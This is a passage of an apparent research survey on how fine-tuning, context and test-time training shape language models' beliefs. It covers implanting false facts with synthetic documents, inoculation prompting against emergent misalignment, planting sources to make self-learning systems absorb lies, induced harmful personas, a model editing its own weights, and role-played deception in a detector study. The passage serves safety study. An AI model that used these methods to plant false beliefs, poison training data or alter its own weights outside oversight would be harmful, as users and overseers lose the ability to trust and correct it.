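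Documents labelled as false make a stricter test, because adding more of them should not make their claims more believable. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such documents. Some described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and each began and ended with a strongly worded warning that the story was untrue. Across several sets of documents, the fine-tuned models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran story the figure was 22%, the same as for models trained on the documents without any warnings. Models readily recognise such claims as fictional when the documents and their warnings are in context.

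Penman then built a module called Goggles that alters the gradients before they change the weights. Goggles was trained to make the fine-tuned model answer like a copy that had the document in its context, along with a statement that the document was fictional. Models fine-tuned with Goggles on documents without any warnings called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. The weights can therefore store a story as fiction, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make them do so. Goggles doesn't weigh evidence either, since it would presumably make a model treat true documents as fiction too.

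### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that fine-tuning can take account of sources, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random string such as "xyz". Other training examples defined the strings, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

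In a second round, the model trained only on definitions of new strings, with no questions to show which were correct. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The training loss was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering.

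Overlap between gradients may explain how gradient descent can give a trusted source more weight without the model evaluating its reliability. This overlap determines how much training on one input affects the model's output on another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, during the first round of fine-tuning, the gradients for a definition became more similar to those for the matching questions if the definition had the reliable tag. Training on such a definition therefore changes the answers to those questions more.

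The model also doesn't seem to retrieve a definition's source when it later answers a question. A simple classifier could not identify which tag the definition had carried from the model's activations during the answer.

The effect is real but small and fragile. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, and it depended on the definitions' word order. On one test, new definitions with a tag the model had never encountered worked even better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

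They also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were correct. When the tags predicted nothing, the model treated them alike, as it should. This may be why credible names made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. In the first round, the tag predicted correctness perfectly, and the model had thousands of questions on which relying on it helped. A famous university's name on a web page predicts much less reliably whether the page is true.

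### Instructions that account for a behaviour

If someone who speaks several languages answers a question in Spanish, this suggests that they prefer Spanish, unless somebody has just told them to use it. In that case the instruction explains the answer, so the answer is no longer evidence of a preference. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and a technique called inoculation prompting produces something similar in fine-tuning.

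Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

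The technique also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that make models broadly misaligned, including one of insecure code. When they tested the trained models without that sentence, almost none of the misalignment remained, though the models trained on insecure code still learned to write it. This fits the earlier finding that the same code causes little misalignment when the training data present it as material for a security course. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a similar method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning for a production model.

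The instruction's meaning matters, since a similarly worded sentence that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

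A simple explanation is the size of the gradient. With a loss of −log p, where p is the model's probability of answering in Spanish, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of a Spanish answer has size 1 − p. This is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.05, about a twentieth as large, if the instruction has already raised p to 0.95. Tan and colleagues give a similar account, in which the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

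Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this account's prediction that instructions protect better if they more strongly produce the behaviour before training. In four of its five cases, the correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, where a model learned from code that cheated on its tests, several instructions protected well even though none had made the original model cheat. They may have made cheating more probable without making it common enough to observe, but the account doesn't predict this result in any obvious way. Wording can also matter more than it should. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective.

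The same account may explain why these instructions work and warnings don't. The instruction "You always speak in Spanish" makes a Spanish answer likely, but a warning that a story is false doesn't make it likely that the story will be about Ed Sheeran winning a sprint, so the model still has to change a lot to predict the text.

### Teaching a model how to update

Fine-tuning can also improve how a model uses evidence in its context. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user with hidden preferences about price, departure time, duration and number of stops. After each of five rounds, the model is told which flight the user preferred.

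One version of Gemma-2 9B was fine-tuned on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. In new cases, the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model's rate of agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

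The assistant's imperfect answers teach better than correct ones partly because the correct choice in an early round depends on preferences that the model can't yet know, while the assistant's recommendation uses only the evidence so far. The measure also favours the version trained on the assistant's answers, because it scores agreement with the assistant.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also used simple classifiers to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations. The Bayesian-trained version's beliefs were closer to the correct posterior. Transferring these beliefs to the other version made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still less Bayesian than the Bayesian-trained version's. The other version therefore had less accurate beliefs and also used them less well.

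This kind of training changes the model's rule for updating and is not itself an update. The model got no evidence that Bayes' rule is a good one. Skyrms describes a prisoner whose mindworm makes him conclude the opposite of what the evidence supports. A trainer could have taught the model his rule by the same method, using his recommendations instead.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that fine-tuning changes beliefs "without any rational updating" is too strong. A model that works out from thousands of distances that City 50337 is Paris has reached a conclusion the data support, and it would have reached a different one if the facts had been different. A model that learns more from text whose tag has a good record is also doing part of what a rational reader does.

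Both are by-products of lowering the loss, but so is updating in context, which exists only because pre-training rewarded it. The more important difference is that a gradient step depends on the loss, not on how well the data support the belief. Lowering the loss and following the evidence lead to the same belief when the data depend on the facts, as the distances did, but not when someone would have written the same text whether or not it was true. Earlier training can teach a network to distinguish these cases to some extent, but ordinary fine-tuning did not distinguish them even when every document included a statement that it was false.

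A weaker claim therefore still holds: fine-tuning does not reliably weigh its data as evidence, so the fact that training produced a belief does not show that the belief has any support. For goals, fine-tuning may not weigh its data as evidence at all. In these experiments, inoculation comes closest to training that takes account of reasons for a behaviour, but it blocks writing in capital letters as readily as it blocks malice.

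## Systems in which the two channels merge

So far, this report has distinguished new evidence, which changes a network's input, from training, which changes its weights. An objector could say that this distinction is only a choice of description, because the effect of any context can also be described as a change to the weights. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice to some newer systems, which actually change their weights as they process input.

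### Context as an implicit weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make the objection precise. A Transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small network called an MLP. The attention layer mixes information from the context into the activations for the current word, and the MLP multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context and a + δ its output with it. The MLP then computes W(a + δ). It would get the same result from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, with

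ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² = aᵀa is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is exactly what the context added. The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector, and it is the smallest change that has this effect.

Suppose one row of W is (3, 1) and a is (1, 2), so the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The context shifts a by (1, −1) to (2, 1), which raises the output to 7. The formula adds 2 × (1, 2)/5 = (0.4, 0.8) to the row, and the new row, (3.4, 1.8), also gives 7 when multiplied by the original a.

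The result also holds for stacks of blocks, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. But the network never computes ΔW, and each word needs its own. In the example, a word with a = (2, −1) gets an output of 5 from both the old row and the new one, so the change made for the first word doesn't affect this word's output, even if the context is relevant to both. Fine-tuning instead makes one change that applies to every later input. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no fixed weight change can reproduce a context's effect exactly, though one fitted to many queries came close in a small regression model.

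The formula also holds for untrained networks and irrelevant contexts, so it can't show that a network has learned anything, just as Diaconis and Zabell's theorem can't show that a change of credence was rational.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

An earlier result makes a stronger claim under narrower conditions. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a simple model predicts y as ωx. After one step on the squared error from a starting value ω₀, its prediction for a new x is

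ω₀x + η Σ (yᵢ − ω₀xᵢ)(xᵢx), summed over the pairs.

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum directly. It multiplies the error on each pair by the similarity between the old input and the new one, which here is xᵢx. With ω₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step raises ω to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Attention gives the same prediction, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

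This proof assumes attention without its usual normalisation, examples given as number pairs, and specially chosen weights. It shows that a network could work this way, but not that a language model reading prose does. Dherin and colleagues derive the same step from their own formula under these assumptions. They also note that any series of weight changes counts as gradient descent if the loss may differ at each step. Their experiment is better evidence. In a Transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes and those from real fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions.

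Even an exact match would not show that fine-tuning generally amounts to weighing evidence, because regression on honest examples is one of the cases where a gradient step can agree with Bayes' rule.

### Context and steering on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put context and steering vectors into one formula. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also added a steering vector of strength m to its activations. The log-odds that the next answer fits the persona are

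log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no examples or steering, and a and γ set the strength of the two influences. The exponent lets later examples count for less. With α = 0, every example would count in full, as independent evidence should.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The persona then becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 36.

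For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas. Its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. But the formula describes averages over many prompts, covers only two alternatives at a time, and fails when steering is very strong. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

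Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, because steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the input is. The formula alone can't establish this interpretation, since priors and evidence both enter log-odds by addition. The measured behaviour also doesn't distinguish a change in belief from a change in goal. A model might answer like a psychopath because it infers that the conversation calls for one, or because it has taken on a psychopath's aims.

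In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues found that the formula applies only when the vector is added at every position, not just once. In two models, new tosses largely removed the effect of a vector added once, but a neutral passage did not. Adding a vector at every position is arithmetically the same as changing a layer's bias, a weight that the layer adds to every output. One can therefore describe persistent steering as a change to either the activations or the weights.

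### Training on the input

In test-time training, a model really does update some of its weights while it processes an input. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, offer a clear example. A document enters in chunks of, for instance, 1,024 tokens. Most weights stay fixed, but in some blocks the last matrix of the MLP can change. The model processes each chunk with the current matrix W and then updates it:

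new W = W + η Σ v zᵀ, summed over the tokens in the chunk,

where z is the activation vector that reaches the matrix at a token, and v is a target built from the tokens that follow. If "Zarnok" is followed by "Castle" in an early chunk, the update makes a later "Zarnok" push the prediction towards "Castle". At the end of the document, the matrix returns to its pre-trained values, so nothing persists. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on a test with 128,000-token inputs from 74.8% to 77.0%.

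This is a gradient step, but it works much like attention. For a later activation q, the updated matrix gives

Wq + η Σ v (z·q),

which again multiplies a stored value by a similarity and adds up the results. The model could produce the same output by leaving W alone and keeping v and z for every earlier token. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show that a broad class of test-time training methods amounts to a learned form of simplified attention. In such systems, "changing the weights" and "remembering the context" can describe one computation.

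Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, go further by preparing a model to benefit from later training. During pre-training, the model takes gradient steps as it reads each sequence, and an outer training loop adjusts its starting weights so that those steps improve its later predictions. Hase and colleagues doubted that ordinary pre-training teaches a model to respond sensibly to later training, but this method makes such a response the training objective. In a toy model without attention, gradient steps from ordinary starting weights barely helped, while steps from prepared weights worked almost as well as full attention.

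However, the updated weights record the text poorly. With 128,000 tokens of input, the full method predicted text slightly better than a Transformer with full attention, but it found a hidden passkey only 6% of the time, while the Transformer found it 99% of the time. A system like this may therefore keep the effect of a piece of evidence after losing the evidence itself, as can happen with ordinary fine-tuning.

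### Changes that outlast the input

Other systems turn a context into a weight change that can last. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a second network that reads the activations a document produces and outputs a LoRA adapter (a small addition to the weights) in one pass, without a gradient step. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that adapters made this way are similar across documents, while those from ordinary fine-tuning are nearly unrelated. So the two methods can change the same weights in very different forms, even when they start from the same document.

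In context distillation, a teacher model with a text in its context trains a student model without it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on answers it generates itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher's context contained both an article and a worked answer, and 75% when it contained only the article. The teacher interprets the text in context, and training copies the result into the student's weights.

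A model can also produce its own training data. In SEAL (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025), a model rewrites new information as fine-tuning examples and may specify training settings. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its updated version does better on a task. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its weights to write each new context. The same weights make these choices, so each write changes how the model chooses as well as what it has stored.

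The most direct case involves no training. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a 27-billion-parameter model examined its graded answers to maths problems. The model found a direction in its activations that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that direction in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports that the researchers also gave a model a deliberately broken version of itself, which it repaired.

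### Where to draw the line

These cases let us test several criteria for separating the two kinds of experience. The table compares the cases on the three criteria that are easiest to observe.

| | Where the change is | What ends it | Who picks the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Activations | Removing the text | Usually the user |
| Test-time training by Feng and colleagues | Weights | The end of the document | Usually the user |
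| *Doc-to-LoRA* adapter | Added weights | Removing the adapter | Whoever supplies the document |
| Self-written data in SEAL | Weights | Later training | The model, from new input |
| Fan and colleagues' self-editing | Weights | A later edit | The model |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | Later training | The developer |

The location of a change is the easiest criterion to check, and it still identifies what an engineer has to save or restore. But it groups test-time training with fine-tuning because both change weights, even though test-time training acts as a memory of one document.

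Duration works better for that case but fails for others. An agent that saves a note and rereads it every day can use the same evidence for years without any weight change. A model may also quickly lose a fact it was trained on. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned facts one after another, and earlier facts lasted much better when the later facts were trained with varied examples. Varying the examples for the earlier fact had no clear effect. How long a trained fact lasts may therefore depend more on later training than on how the model learned it.

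Who chose the data affects whether they are good evidence, but it doesn't distinguish the two channels either. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that push a network towards a chosen behaviour, so someone can select a context as deliberately as a training set. In SEAL, the model writes its own training data, but a gradient step still changes its weights.

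The remaining criterion is whether the change results from the system's own assessment of the information. A gradient step depends on what the model already expects, but often in the wrong way. The lower the probability the model assigns to a claim, the more the step raises the claim's log-odds, whereas under Bayes' rule equally strong evidence would move the log-odds of any claim by the same amount.

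Systems that train on whatever surprises them can be more prone to learning falsehoods, as Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) show in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. Their models learned from a stream of true and false claims. A model that selected surprising claims learned 99.5% of the lies about facts it had known, compared with 88.9% for one that selected claims at random.

Adding a check helps only if it uses more than the model's existing beliefs. Metales and Grabenheinrich held back claims that strongly contradicted the original model. This caught many lies but blocked legitimate updates about as often. When a lie was compared with a legitimate update, the lie contradicted the model more strongly only 53% of the time. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) had a model question itself about each surprising passage before training on it. Real discoveries passed 82% of the checks on average, and plausible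 fabrications passed 79%.

When Metales and Grabenheinrich let a trusted outside source override the block, the share of legitimate updates that the model learned rose from 24% to 98%. But when an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the share of such lies that the model learned rose from 8% to 29%. Language models acting as judges had the opposite fault, accepting only 30% to 40% of legitimate updates that came with a source, even though they had been told the source was correct.

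Even a good check covers only the decision to learn a claim, and training may change other things. With the trusted sources, the model kept 91% of the unrelated facts it had known, compared with 97% when it blocked most updates. The evidence supported the new facts but gave no reason to lose the old ones. Fan and colleagues' model raises a similar issue. It may have had good evidence that a certain direction was harming its answers, but the edit was an action based on that belief, and the model had not necessarily assessed the edit's other effects.

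Assessment is therefore the best of the four criteria for evidential updating, provided it applies to the whole change. It comes in degrees and doesn't match the distinction between context and weights. A model reading a context can fail to meet the criterion, as when it adopts a suggestion it would have rejected if asked to check it. Test-time training could meet it if preparation made the gradient steps respond to the strength and source of the evidence, but better prediction alone doesn't show that they do.

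An experimenter can test for this by keeping a claim the same, varying how well the evidence supports it, and measuring whether the change varies with that support. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues suggest training one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on the resulting probability, then giving both the same contrary observations. If the first model learned both the probability and how much evidence supported it, the two models should revise at different rates. They leave that experiment to future work.

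## Resistance to evidence: how it is measured and what causes it

Experimenters measure resistance to evidence by keeping a model's weights fixed, putting contrary information in its context, and recording how much its answers and actions change. To interpret the result, they also need to know how strong the information is, because a model that keeps its view after a weak argument may be behaving sensibly.

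For a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' rule provides a scale. Suppose the information is K times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. It should then divide the model's odds on the claim by K, which lowers the log-odds by log K. One can define

responsiveness = (log-odds before − log-odds after)/log K,

so that an ideal Bayesian scores 1 and a model that ignores the information scores 0. With K = 9, a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9:1) should fall to 0.5. A model that falls only to 0.75 (odds of 3:1) has a responsiveness of 0.5. But a model that starts at 0.999 should fall only to about 0.991. Its answer hardly changes, although its responsiveness is 1. The log-odds scale therefore separates a strong prior from a failure to use the evidence, while the raw change in the answer does not.

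With real claims, nobody knows K for a news article or an argument, so researchers mostly compare how a model responds to the same information presented in different ways, or to information that points the other way. They also need to control for wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues distinguish 17 ways a user can express a belief, which differ in form, tone, certainty and the kind of support offered. They pair these with known facts to test how much the phrasing alone affects whether a model follows the user or its own knowledge. Recording a model's actions as well as its answers also matters, because fine-tuning on synthetic documents can change what a model says about a subject without changing what it does in later tasks.

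### Beliefs implanted by training

The most thorough tests of this kind are those of Slocum and colleagues, who tried to dislodge the 24 false claims they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

- Five concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. One was that the US never implemented the tariffs it announced in April 2025.
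- Five were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a rival league in 2022.
- Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Nine were "egregious", such as gravity following an inverse cube law or the Berlin Wall being a Western fabrication.

They compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions at the start of the context) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit. For SDF, they mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents about each claim with the same number of ordinary web pages. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

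In one test, researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely weakened the SDF beliefs but greatly weakened the prompted ones. For example, after the warning, the SDF model still answered that Kansas voters had passed an August 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The prompted model had retained the real result and had been answering in line with the prompt.

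In another test, researchers showed the model a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was false in it. SDF models usually missed the claim unless it was egregious. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Models were somewhat better at finding the error when told that another model had written the text than when told they had written it themselves.

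In a third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models mostly kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the training documents, while prompted models often gave in. But keeping the belief was sometimes reasonable. In the published exchange about Kansas, the opponent argued mainly that such a narrow victory could not have brought an abortion ban into force at once. This does not show that the amendment failed, so someone who believed it had passed had little reason to reconsider. The prompted model eventually admitted that its story was "problematic", even though its opponent had offered no evidence about the actual vote.

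Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and used several methods to make the resulting models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. The models switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Longer reasoning adds no new evidence, and a model that reasons from a false belief may only find more support for it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning deeply held beliefs, in which case future models might behave differently.

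### Argument and evidence

Argument and scrutiny hardly changed the SDF beliefs, but detailed contrary evidence did. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe a simulated task in which the model's belief in the implanted claim fell substantially after it searched the web and found a full account of the true facts. The same account had less effect when a user supplied it, though more if the user sounded authoritative, and it had the least effect in a system prompt. In every form, it reduced belief much more than telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs or pointing out contradictions.

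The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, giving the original model search results that supported the false claims. For most types of claim, it adopted the falsehood about as readily as the SDF models had returned to the truth, so the implanted falsehoods were about as resistant to contrary evidence as the model's ordinary knowledge.

This is roughly how a belief should behave on Michael Smith's account. An experimenter who had stopped after the debates might have concluded that the same state could not be changed. But models may simply tend to accept whatever a search tool returns, which would also explain the result of the reversed experiment. Slocum and colleagues attribute the effect to a general sensitivity to authoritative claims in the context.

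SDF beliefs took hold more firmly when the claim was more plausible to begin with. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor. Beliefs in egregious claims were brittle, possibly because these claims conflict with a large body of knowledge that fine-tuning leaves in place.

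Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations with simple classifiers called probes. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements tended to classify both SDF and prompted claims as true, except for the most egregious ones. This result alone would have predicted resistance poorly, since the models abandoned the prompted claims under scrutiny. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using implanted claims as well as ordinary ones. These identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successful probes may not have detected disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary text does, and a probe could have detected traces of that.

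### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a separate training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained the model on documents supporting many different false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it supported. They then put new claims in the slot.

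A response counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

These beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back. The user asked whether the claim was accurate, then objected that it contradicted reliable sources, then said they had checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. The researchers counted a belief as held only if the model asserted it at the start and after both objections. Prompt-conditioned SDF did better on this test than ordinary prompting, but worse than SDF on the single claim. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt improved the result. However, Sutradhar and Roger point out that such training could teach a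 model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the claim.

Claims about events after the model's cutoff were among the weakest, which is surprising because the model knew nothing that contradicted them. The researchers think the model attributed the information to the prompt because the prompt was its only source on these events. Slocum and colleagues had found such claims among the easiest to implant by SDF. A belief can therefore be fragile because of the source the model attributes it to, even if it contradicts nothing else the model knows.

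Results from a larger model show why the strict definition of belief matters. After training on 1,000 or more claims, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claim in its prompt about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following whatever claim filled the slot in its prompt.

They also checked the 8-billion-parameter model with a "Jacobian lens", a method that translates activations partway through the network into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. When the original model had a false claim in its prompt, these words appeared well above their usual rate. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false claims in the slot than for true ones. This is some evidence that the model was not rejecting the claims internally, and it doesn't depend on the model's written answers.

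### A persona that contrary context could partly undo

In 2026, researchers also tested language models' beliefs about themselves by giving them harmless biographical questions and answers that together fitted a notorious historical figure, without naming him. With no change to its weights, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as this figure after about six examples, and did so almost every time after fifteen. Its answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful, although none of the examples concerned ethics or politics.

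The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such examples and tried to reverse the effect by filling the context with answers in which the model described itself as an ordinary AI, for instance by saying that it had no body and so didn't wear glasses. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the model identified as the figure 71% of the time, and the answers in the context recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, the model identified as the figure 99% of the time, and the answers recovered only 14%.

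The researchers interpret this as a prior that training gradually strengthens. On that reading, the model may be no less responsive to evidence after five epochs, but resist it more because its prior is stronger. For example, if the contrary examples divide the odds of the persona by 20 in both cases, the model that starts at 71% falls to 11%, while the one that starts at 99% falls only to 83%.

However, early in training, the first four to eight contrary examples made the persona more common. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data, and the format influenced the model before the content of the answers could outweigh it.

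In a further experiment, they trained a model to adopt the persona only when a question carried certain formatting marks. The model identified as the figure 60% of the time when the marks were present. Contrary examples with the marks reduced this to zero, but contrary examples without them raised it to 72%. The model had apparently learned to treat marked and unmarked questions as separate situations, so evidence about one did not correct its behaviour in the other.

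The researchers believe that personas induced by context are largely role-play. The models often recognise that the user wants them to take on a character, and work out which one from the examples. Early experiments suggest that this is less true of personas produced by fine-tuning, but the researchers don't yet have a clear way to tell when a persona is role-play. If they are right, contrary examples in the context may signal the end of the role-play when the persona came from context, but compete with a trained self-description when it came from fine-tuning.

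### Yielding without evidence

Low resistance doesn't show that a model weighs evidence well. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after they debated or read. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. The figure was 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it by offering information, and almost as high, at 64.4%, when the other model told it that high-status people supported the opposing view.

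Models can change their stated positions even when no one is trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long political works, and models generally moved toward the views they had read. To test whether the relevant content was responsible, Geng and colleagues took three conservative works that had changed Grok 4's position in 90% of cases. They blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, and the rate was still 90%. They conclude that the broader framing of a text mattered more than specific information about the topic.

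The 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a shift of 90%, so relevant content was sufficient but not necessary. In DeepSeek-V3.1, blanking out 200 sentences reduced the shift from 16.7% to 6.7%. The test was small, and it selected sentences by similarity of topic rather than by their value as evidence. The results therefore support the more limited conclusion that, at least in Grok 4, most of the shift did not require the passages that bore most directly on the question. A model like this could look open-minded whenever the general slant of its context happened to be correct.

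Stated positions and actions also moved by different amounts. Geng and colleagues measured actions by giving models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% of debates but its choice of action in 40.0%. GPT-5's stated positions shifted early in a conversation and then levelled off, while its actions kept changing. An experimenter who recorded only stated positions, or stopped after two rounds, would have measured a different degree of resistance.

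### Telling the causes apart

When behaviour persists despite contrary evidence, there are at least five possible causes. For each cause, a different change to the experiment should affect the behaviour.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A strong prior | Add more independent evidence | Credence falls steadily, and the behaviour eventually changes |
| Evidence that doesn't reach the decision | Present the same evidence in the form in which the decision arises | The behaviour changes, though the content is the same |
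| Distrust of the source | Present the same evidence from a source the model trusts | The behaviour changes |
| Role-play | Tell the model it can stop pretending | The behaviour changes without new evidence |
| A goal | Measure belief and action separately | Belief changes, but the action doesn't |

More evidence can overcome a strong prior only if the prior gives the alternative a nonzero probability and the pieces of evidence are independent. In small problems, an experimenter can calculate how much evidence should be enough. With real claims, it is hard to distinguish a very strong prior from a dogmatic one, which gives the alternative zero probability.

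The persona that depended on formatting is a clear case of evidence that the network did not use in its decision. The CoinRun agent could be a more basic case, because it may not have recognised the displaced coin. An experimenter can check whether a network has registered the contrary evidence by asking a language model to report it or, with other networks, by looking for it in the activations. Even if the network has registered the evidence, the part that picks actions may not use it.

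A model that often receives false claims from users may be right to discount them, which makes the push-back test weak. In it, the user says that authoritative references disagree with the model's answer but quotes none of them. The model could therefore keep its answer because it discounts the user's claim rather than because its belief is firm.

Role-play can look like belief or resistance to evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, studied prompts that cast a model as a character, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro played this part with stage directions. Models given such prompts almost always dropped the character when the researchers told them they could stop role-playing and asked about their identity.

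When a more plausible system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, however, Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, although convincing evidence could do so. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen really changed its belief about its identity. They consider whether it was only following its system prompt faithfully, but the result for "pretend" counts against this. Their test is still limited, because a model that follows instructions closely might take being told to stop role-playing as an order to give a different answer, and so abandon a sincere belief.

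Testing models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm avoids part of that problem. Slocum and colleagues did this with SDF models and with a model told to pretend that a false claim was true. The pretending model abandoned the claim much more often, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. The SDF models kept giving the false answer even though it conflicted with their aim of avoiding harm, as one would expect if they believed it.

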